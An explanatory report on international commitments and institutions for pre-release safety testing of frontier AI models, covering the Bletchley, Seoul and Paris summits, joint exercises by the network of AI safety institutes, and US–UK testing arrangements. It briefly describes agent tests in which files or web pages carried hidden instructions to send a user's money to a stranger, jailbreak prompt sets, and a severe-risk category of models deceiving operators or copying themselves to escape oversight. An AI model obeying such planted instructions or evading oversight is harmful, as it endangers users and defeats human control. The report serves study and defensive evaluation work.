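# The Seoul commitments, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and who tests frontier AI models

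## What did governments and companies promise about testing at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris?

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have made non-binding agreements about testing the most capable AI models for severe risks, such as help with building biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. Most of the wording comes from international summits at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024) and Paris (February 2025). The summit texts leave much undecided about who should do the testing, and in autumn 2026 this became an open dispute between the US and UK governments.

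### What testing before release involves

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer is. Pre-deployment testing means evaluating such a model's dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards around them, before the developer releases it to customers or the public.

For biological weapons, testers try to measure how much the model adds to what a person could do without it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes the usual methods. Biologists write long questions about the difficult steps, and testers compare the model's answers with those of experts. In an "uplift trial", researchers give some participants the model and withhold it from others, then compare how far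 each group gets. Testers also check whether the model can do parts of the work by itself, such as acquiring a pathogen.

The results can only be interpreted against a threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set one of its thresholds at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such a weapon. OpenAI's equivalent is a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, measured against the tools available in 2021.

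Before release, a model runs only on machines that its developer controls. Outside testers cannot buy access or download a copy, so they depend on the company for an account, enough queries and enough time. They also want a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, since refusals can hide what the model can do and a determined user may find a way around them. The company can decline to provide any of this. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, graded nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the institute that the longest continuous access they gave an outside tester before release was between two and three weeks.

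Some of the outside testers are AI safety institutes, which are government-backed technical bodies that evaluate advanced AI models. Britain and the United States both launched one around the time of the Bletchley summit. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts these launches among the summit's major tangible outcomes. The British body, UK AISI, is now called the AI Security Institute. The American one, in the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and changed its name again in 2026.

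### Bletchley, November 2023

Two texts came out of Bletchley, and people often run them together. China signed the one that has little to do with government testing.

The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists twenty-eight countries, including China, plus the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories said developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for keeping powerful systems safe, including through safety tests and evaluations. They set themselves an agenda of developing evaluation metrics, testing tools and public-sector expertise, with approaches that "may differ based on national circumstances". No government promised to test anything, and the signatories asked companies only for "context-appropriate transparency" about their plans.

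A smaller group of governments and companies met on the summit's second day to discuss testing. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, but not China. The companies it lists are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

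These governments went further by recognising "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on frontier models "developed within their countries", both before and after deployment. Under this wording, the country where the developer builds the model takes the lead, but its government does not have to run the tests itself. An outside contractor could run them.

The country of development would work with "other governments with aligned interests and relevant capabilities as appropriate". It would plan to share the results with countries where the model will be deployed, if it could do so safely and securely. The arrangement was "without prejudice" to the responsibility of those countries to protect their own citizens. This wording can be read to support both the view that testing belongs to the home country and the view that every country exposed to a model has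 a stake in testing it.

The publicity went further than the chair's statement, which contains no promise by any company to hand over a model. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced a historic agreement to test models together before and after release. He said of the companies, "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework." Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the same press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

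### What the companies signed in Seoul

Six months later, on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments got sixteen companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) from China. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records an addition to the list on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, had joined, which brought the total to twenty.

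The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, has eight numbered clauses under three "outcomes":

- Outcome 1 (clauses I to V) is about managing risk. Companies will assess their models, set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, and plan what to do when a model reaches one. If they cannot keep a risk below its threshold, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
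- Outcome 2 (clause VI) is about accountability inside the company, meaning assigned roles and enough resources.
- Outcome 3 (clauses VII and VIII) is about transparency towards outsiders, governments included.

They also promised to publish a safety framework, a document showing how they do all this, before the Paris summit.

Under the Seoul commitments, companies *will* assess the risks of a model before deploying it, but they only "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". Clause I lists "independent third-party evaluators", the companies' "home governments" and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate" as examples of who might produce those results. A company could meet this commitment by reading an existing outside evaluation, without having to commission one. In the preamble, the signatories affirm a little more firmly a commitment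 to "internal and external red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for severe threats, but they don't specify who the outsiders should be or whether they should finish before release.

The information-sharing clause is structured the same way. Under clause VII, companies will be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They "should still share" what they cannot publish with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". Only clause VIII uses a plain "will" about the involvement of outsiders, but it requires companies only to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", so a company that involves none can comply by saying so.

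The end of the text defines "home governments" by headquarters, as "the government of the country in which the organisation is headquartered". That is the United States for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, France for Mistral, and China for Zhipu. Google signed as a single organisation, so its home government is also the United States, even though its DeepMind laboratory is based in London. None of the twenty signatories has its headquarters in Britain, so the British government, which co-sponsored the pledge and had just built an institute to test frontier models, is not the home government of any of them.

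So the commitments do not require any company to involve a foreign government in testing. A foreign institute can take part only if the company counts it as a third-party evaluator or trusted actor, or if the company's home government deems it appropriate. Under the text, even the home government has no right to take part.

### What the governments signed in Seoul

The same ten countries and the European Union that had attended the Bletchley testing session took part in the leaders' session of the Seoul summit. The leaders annexed to their declaration a *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. The *Statement of Intent* lists joint evaluations, shared technical resources and the exchange of information about models' capabilities and risks as possible forms of cooperation between institutes. The leaders also said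 they aimed to build an international network, which governments launched that November.

The next day, 22 May, ministers from a wider group of twenty-seven nations and the EU signed a separate statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* notes that China attended in person, but China is not among the signatories. The ministers recognise their role in "promoting credible external evaluations" of risky frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", according to the text reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). This wording is somewhat weaker than at Bletchley, where a smaller group spoke of "seeing that" such evaluations happen. The statement also no longer mentions sharing results with the countries where models are deployed. Ministers planned instead to share best practices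 and evaluation datasets, which don't show how a particular model performed.

The new element was thresholds for severe risk. Ministers agreed that a model could pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out with companies, civil society and academics the level at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, but they did not promise to agree on those proposals.

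The signatory companies have not agreed on shared thresholds. Tech Monitor observed at the time of the summit that they had no common and precise definition, and each went on to write its own. Microsoft's "high" level for known weapons involves a meaningful boost to someone with a science or engineering education, while G42, the Abu Dhabi company, is concerned with an individual who has only introductory biology. Cohere's policy covers malware and discriminatory outputs and has no biological threshold. In December 2025, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published policies. Testers who measure how much a model helps a novice still have no internationally agreed figure to compare the result with.

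### Paris, February 2025

The thresholds and the companies' frameworks were due at the Paris summit, but the French and Indian hosts had other priorities. According to the list in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, their closing statement was about open and ethical AI, innovation, the future of work, sustainability and international coordination. The words "safe" and "secure" appeared only in a list of adjectives. The signatories commended the two earlier summits and took note of the voluntary commitments made there, but added nothing about who should test a model or when.

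Around sixty governments signed the Paris declaration. Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that China was one of them. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, apparently for opposite reasons. The Law Gazette quotes a British spokesperson as saying that the statement lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions of national security. The US government gave no official reason, but JD Vance, the US vice president, had told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

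The people who cared most about testing were also unimpressed. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* records that the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign such a vague document, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

### Which companies kept the Seoul promise?

The deadline for publishing a safety framework was 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen original signatories shortly afterwards and found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. METR, which counted published policies without judging their quality, found in March 2025 that twelve companies had one.

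That December, the number of signatories that had published a framework was still twelve of twenty. The eight missing companies included all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR's list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that the other five were Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, IBM and Samsung. IBM and Samsung were partial cases, as IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the twelve published documents in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and gave them low scores.

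The most recent tracking is the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, which uses evidence up to 3 June and covers seven of the twenty signatories. It separates whether a company published a framework from the more relevant question of whether anyone outside the company tested its flagship model before release.

| Signatory and model | Safety framework | Outside testers before release |
|---|---|---|
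| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Published | UK AISI |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Published | CAISI, UK AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, individual red-teamers |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Published | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Published | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and others |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Published | None specified |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Not published | None commissioned |
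| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Not published | No public mention |

Four of the seven did what the Seoul text suggests but does not require. The companies mostly set the conditions themselves. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results from the pre-release period, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say over what their own published reports include about the tests. Meta's outside testers finished before the company put Muse Spark into broad internal use, while OpenAI's finished only after GPT-5.5 was in use across the company. Whether OpenAI's timing is consistent with the promise to assess risks "before deploying" depends on whether internal use counts as deployment, a term the commitments do not define.

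All seven companies fail a stricter test. The institute found none that had hired independent experts to check the company's own dangerous-capability evaluations, including whether it had reported them accurately and drawn the right conclusions. Such a check is arguably more useful than a few extra tests, because companies usually base release decisions on their own evaluations. METR has moved in this direction with a risk report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and some non-public information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the risk report as the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind so far.

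The index also found that companies had retreated from the strongest promise in the Seoul text, the commitment in clause IV to stop. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text leaves room for this because signatories may change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly. It would take a close reading of each revised framework to show that a company had broken clause IV rather than reinterpreted it.

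The institute's grades call for some caution. It campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its graders share that concern, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out. It also relies largely on what companies disclose, which it cannot verify, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little will look worse than it is. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises developers who release their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. It argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe. That is a fair point about scrutiny after release, but it has less bearing on testing beforehand, when an open model is as much under its developer's control as any other, and it does not explain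 the missing framework.

Legislation has since begun to overlap with the Seoul commitments. California now requires large frontier developers to publish, by the time they release a new model, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, a legal requirement close to clause VIII. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary to join but requires more of its signatories. They must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Mistral signed the code although it has published no Seoul framework, while Meta has published a framework but declined to sign the code.

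## What has the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested?

The network, which leaders proposed in the Seoul Statement of Intent, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members have run three joint testing exercises, the first in the weeks before that meeting. In each, several members ran agreed tests on the same model and compared methods and results, mainly to learn how to test together rather than to score the models.

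### What the members agreed in San Francisco

Italy and Germany had signed the Seoul statement and seemed likely to join the network. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, the US secretaries of commerce and state announced in September 2024 that Kenya would be the final member instead. The United States was the network's first chair.

The US government's launch fact sheet, *U.S. Department of Commerce and U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, lists four areas of work: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and inclusion and information sharing. It was published by NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute. In their mission statement, the members called the Network "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". Governments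 and philanthropies also committed more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content such as fake images.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) says that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. "Actionable" means a result should lead to a decision, for instance because someone has set in advance how much risk is tolerable. "Reproducible" means an independent evaluator could repeat and check the work. The members wanted assessment throughout a system's life, "as appropriate, including before advanced AI systems are deployed".

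Neither text gives a member the right to see an unreleased model or another member's confidential results. Members "retain flexibility to conduct, apply, and adapt any risk assessments", and anyone who discloses sensitive information should consider safety, privacy and commercial interests. Cooperation "may involve" joint risk assessments but does not have to. A member that wants to test a model before release has to arrange it outside the Network, with the developer or another government.

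On the same day, the United States, the Network's first chair, announced a second body, the TRAINS taskforce. It brings together the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health to test models for national security risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. So from the start, the United States had a purely national body for the most sensitive tests.

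### The three exercises

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Languages | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B, already public | Fourteen, in one of three tests | Automatic scoring against known answers |
| Multilingual, February 2025 | Singapore, with Japan and the UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), already public | Ten | An AI judge and human graders |
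| Agents: data leakage and fraud, July 2025 | Singapore | One closed and one open model, unnamed | Nine | Two AI judges and human graders |
| Agents: cybersecurity, July 2025 | UK | Two open models, unnamed | English | Whether the agent solved the task |

For the pilot, the three institutes deliberately chose benchmarks (standard question sets with known answers) that they thought were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. One was a set of school maths problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step, but Singapore measured 89.9% correct, while the United States measured 96.4% and Britain 94.8%. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the teams then swapped code and output logs and traced the gap to different limits on how much the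 model could write and differences in the software that extracted the answer from its text. After they aligned both, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

Scores on a reading-comprehension test varied more widely, though this time no team had made a mistake. Britain scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7. The American team had asked the model to reason before answering and had spent longer refining the instructions. Which score is right depends on whether the tester wants to know how the model performs with basic instructions or how well it can perform with more careful prompting.

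In the second exercise, which tested safeguards, members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and "jailbreaking" (attempts to persuade a model to break its rules). Members first released results on 10 February 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025), and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports them in full. The United States is not listed as a participant in this exercise or the next.

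Human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Other languages mostly scored below English, but within about 10 to 15%. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaking, where only about half of at least one model's answers were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. English scored lower than other languages on privacy, which surprised the testers.

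They also compared the AI judge with the human graders. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.3% in French. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man at a given address. The model explained that the hair would need its root and proper storage, and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted this answer because it was factual and carried a warning. The human grader rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test. The most common kind of disagreement was over answers like this one, which opened with a warning and then gave harmful help.

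Human grading also has problems. Canada's team graded the Cantonese answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants living under Canadian law, and found that some prompts written to test for malicious use no longer tested for it.

### What changed when members tested agents

An agent is a model that plans and uses tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry out a task in steps. The members published their agent exercise in July 2025 to coincide with a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes the exercise as the largest they have run.

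*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks per language for leakage and fraud, all with simulated tools. In some, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, the request was innocent but easy to handle badly, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

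The closed model passed an average of 46% of tasks across the languages, and the open model passed 23%. The best results in the earlier chat-based exercise were around 99%, though with different models and topics. These pass rates are hard to interpret as measures of safety because an agent could also fail by refusing or mishandling a harmless request. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in execution failures. In Farsi, however, lack of skill could make agents seem safer. They often left harmful tasks half finished because they could not use the translated tools, and Canada's team expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

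AI judges did worse on agent tasks than on chat. The two judges disagreed with humans on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and in most languages they were too lenient. In one case, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and both judges classed the request as benign.

Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity tests. They used two public sets of hacking puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden string: Cybench, with 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode, with 79 easier ones. In one set of baseline runs, the stronger model solved about 68% of Intercode and 11% of Cybench. The testers then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), barely improved the results.

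Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, mattered more. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on Intercode by 39%, while Model F was much less sensitive. The report's list of key findings mistakenly attributes the decline to Model F, and AI Security Institute staff repeated the error in their summary.

The test environment caused some failures too. In one Intercode task, agents were told to open encrypt.txt when the file was actually named encrypt.py, and four out of ten attempts failed because of it. Seah and colleagues found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A better agent might have worked around them, but the scores probably understate what these two models could do.

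### Could one country rely on another's test?

The best evidence comes from a later exercise in which only two members, Singapore and South Korea, tested whether three agents leaked private data during twelve office and customer-service tasks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes agreed on the scenarios, the grading criteria and the AI judge, but each built its own test system. In Singapore's system, agents talked directly to a simulated user, while in Korea's they had to call the user as a tool to ask a question. The systems also differed in their simulated software and limits on run length.

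On the six scenarios that Singapore wrote, Model B completed 35 of 60 runs (58.3%) correctly and safely in Singapore's system and 21 of 60 (35.0%) in Korea's. That gap is probably too large to be due to chance. Model B met every applicable safety criterion in all 60 runs in one system and in 59 in the other, so almost all of the difference was in how often it did the job correctly. The other two models got similar overall scores in both systems (10 and 9 runs out of 60 for one, 14 and 16 for the other), so the institutes could not have removed the gap by applying the same correction to every model's scores.

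This matters for severe risks because tests for biological or cyber capability measure what a model *can* do, which is what Singapore and Korea disagreed on. If a government had set its danger threshold at half the tasks, Model B would have crossed it in one country and not in the other. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to bring it out, and a foreign government can't tell which from the score alone.

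In the pilot, the teams settled the question by reading each other's code and logs. That is harder when the logs might contain instructions for making a weapon. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute argued for openness, except for dangerous material. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls this exception "selective disclosure", under which evaluators hold back sensitive details about weapons tests, cyber datasets and successful jailbreaks. This is sensible, but it means partners will find it hardest to check the tests where a mistake would be most serious.

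### No biological weapons and no unreleased models

Neither the three joint exercises nor the later one by Singapore and Korea covered biological weapons, and there is no sign that any of them tested a model before its release. Five of the seven models that members tested in the joint exercises were certainly public: Llama, Mistral Large, Gemma and the two in the cybersecurity tests. Seah and colleagues do not name the other two, the agents in the leakage and fraud tests, but they cite the developers' descriptions of which languages the models support and mention no early access.

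The cybersecurity tests came closest to the severe risks that governments discussed at Bletchley and Seoul, but members used publicly available puzzles, and the models failed about nine in ten of the harder ones. The multilingual results might matter for weapons risks if a model that refuses a dangerous request in English answers it in Telugu, but the members did not test this. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the exercise and notes that more work remains on how cultural weaknesses interact with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

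Saying that the Network tests frontier models is therefore misleading if it means checking the newest ones for severe dangers before public release. Llama 3.1 405B was among the strongest open models of its time, but the members tested it on school maths. Some individual members do test unreleased models, under their own arrangements.

### A new name and a guide to automated tests

In December 2025, members met in San Diego and renamed the Network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

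In February 2026, the members published what they had agreed. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of consensus, including that evaluators should state their objectives, report uncertainty and consider different languages. It also lists five open questions, including what information evaluators should share.

Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, as they completed their first guidance document, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). It is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests, and much of its advice matches problems that arose in the exercises. It recommends starting with small trial runs, keeping full logs, recording every setting and checking AI judges against humans on a representative sample.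 It also recommends dividing the test questions into three sets: a handful for exploring, typically 70–80% for tuning the instructions, and the rest kept unseen until the final run so that the tuning cannot inflate the reported score.

The members left red-teaming, tests of agents, assessments that need domain experts, and human uplift trials out of the guidance. These are central methods for judging biological risk. The members also left out how to interpret results, so the guidance can help two institutes arrive at the same score but not judge whether that score is alarming. Agents are the priority for the next round.

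Some observers took the new name as a retreat. The trade publication MLex highlighted the loss of the word "safety" in two headlines, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) and *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word from their own names that year. The network's stated purpose has also changed. In 2024, the members wanted risk assessments that connected tests to real-world harms, but by February 2026 they had not agreed on whether evaluations should use "risk models", meaning theories of how a capability could lead to harm. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the United States aims for practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

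Members may instead have narrowed the Network to work they could all support. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, a summary from a civil-society project on digital policy, presents the change as a longer-term emphasis on rigorous and comparable methods. The narrower agenda did suit the United States, which had been absent from the second and third exercises but hosted the San Diego meeting. The members also built their guidance on a NIST draft.

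The testing record fits the second reading better, because the exercises were about method from the beginning and the Network had no programme of biological or pre-release tests to abandon. The first reading is a better description of how the Network's stated ambitions changed, since the 2024 texts allowed for the possibility that members would one day assess dangerous systems together and the newer ones mention this much less.

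## Which governments get to test a model before release?

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has a legal right to test a model before its release. Both depend on the developer's consent, which each has obtained through agreements with individual companies.

### The first deals, 2023–2024

In June 2023, a few months before Bletchley, Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models. But Politico reported in April 2024 that three of four leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta) had not yet let UK AISI test a model before release. Google DeepMind had come closest to doing so.

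On 1 April 2024, the British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding between their two institutes. They planned common methods, staff exchanges and at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. The institutes still needed the companies to give them access to unreleased models. That June, Anthropic let UK AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and UK AISI shared the results with the American institute under the memorandum.

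In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The American institute said it would work with UK AISI on its feedback to the companies. The two institutes then jointly tested two unreleased models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October and OpenAI's o1 in December.

The test of the upgraded Sonnet covered biology, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the model with earlier ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The testers asked Sonnet questions with known answers, had it carry out tasks as an agent with tools, and tried to get past its safeguards.

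In biology, the model did worse than human experts on most research tasks but better at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. Access to bioinformatics software improved its results considerably. It solved 36% of UK AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, against 29% for the best comparison model. The testers got past the built-in safeguards in most of their attempts, using public methods.

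Anthropic received the findings before it released the model. The institutes did not say whether release was safe and had no power to delay it.

### The turn to national security

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

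The American institute had recently tested models alongside Britain. That June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept its voluntary agreements with companies and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

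Cooperation between UK AISI and the companies still deepened for a time. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with non-public versions and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The researchers looked for ways around early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. Early access is much more useful to testers than an account on a finished product, because the company can still fix what they find.

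CAISI widened its access in May 2026 through agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. That gave it agreements with five large American developers.

Soon afterwards, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. Gizmodo names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. His office later became central to the dispute with Britain.

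### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary route for the government to examine some models before release. It works in four steps:

1. The government measures a model's cyber capabilities against a classified benchmark.
2. A model that passes the threshold counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. Its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the wider release.
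4. The developer can release the model to trusted partners first, so that they can strengthen their defences before everyone else gets it.

The stated aim is to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft had a 90-day review window. Thirty days would still be longer than the two to three weeks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported as the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester.

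The threshold concerns only cyber capability, so the order's review window and staged release would not apply to a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI could still test such a model for biological risk under its agreements with the companies. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't check whether the threshold is sensible.

That same month, the administration went beyond voluntary measures and imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic then pulled both models, Gold reported for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. The Commerce Department was concerned that users could bypass the models' guardrails, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

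Officials then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that, by July, the government also had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, programmes that give selected organisations early access to models with strong cyber capabilities. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). A company whose competitor had just lost its foreign customers might reasonably have doubted that.

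White House officials met the companies on 4 August to settle the review process, which would apply only to closed models, not to those with downloadable weights. This account, in giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*, comes from people who spoke anonymously about a private meeting. The administration did not publish the framework, and TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) said it was unclear whether officials ever would, or how they would enforce the process.

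AI companies later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a self-regulation pledge, in Washington with Trump presiding. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Incident reports cover what has already gone wrong, so they complement testing before release but can't replace it.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the dispute with Britain

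Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, which blocks high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users, and at launch Anthropic offered it only to "a set of US organisations".

UK AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its launch. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the Financial Times broke the story and that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Comparable American organisations did get access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

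Anthropic's *System Card* for the two models describes testing that took place without the institute. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. For biology and chemistry, it used expert red-teaming, uplift trials and automated tests, often on an earlier version trained without refusals.

The biology experts gave the model a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 no better. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new kind of weapon. The company was less sure about known weapons, so it applied protections as if the model could significantly help people with basic technical training. A second government laboratory might have helped with these judgements.

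UK AISI could still examine Fable 5.1 after its release, like any other customer. But it lost access to the version with fewer safeguards, and it lost the chance to test the model in the weeks before launch, when its findings could have changed the release.

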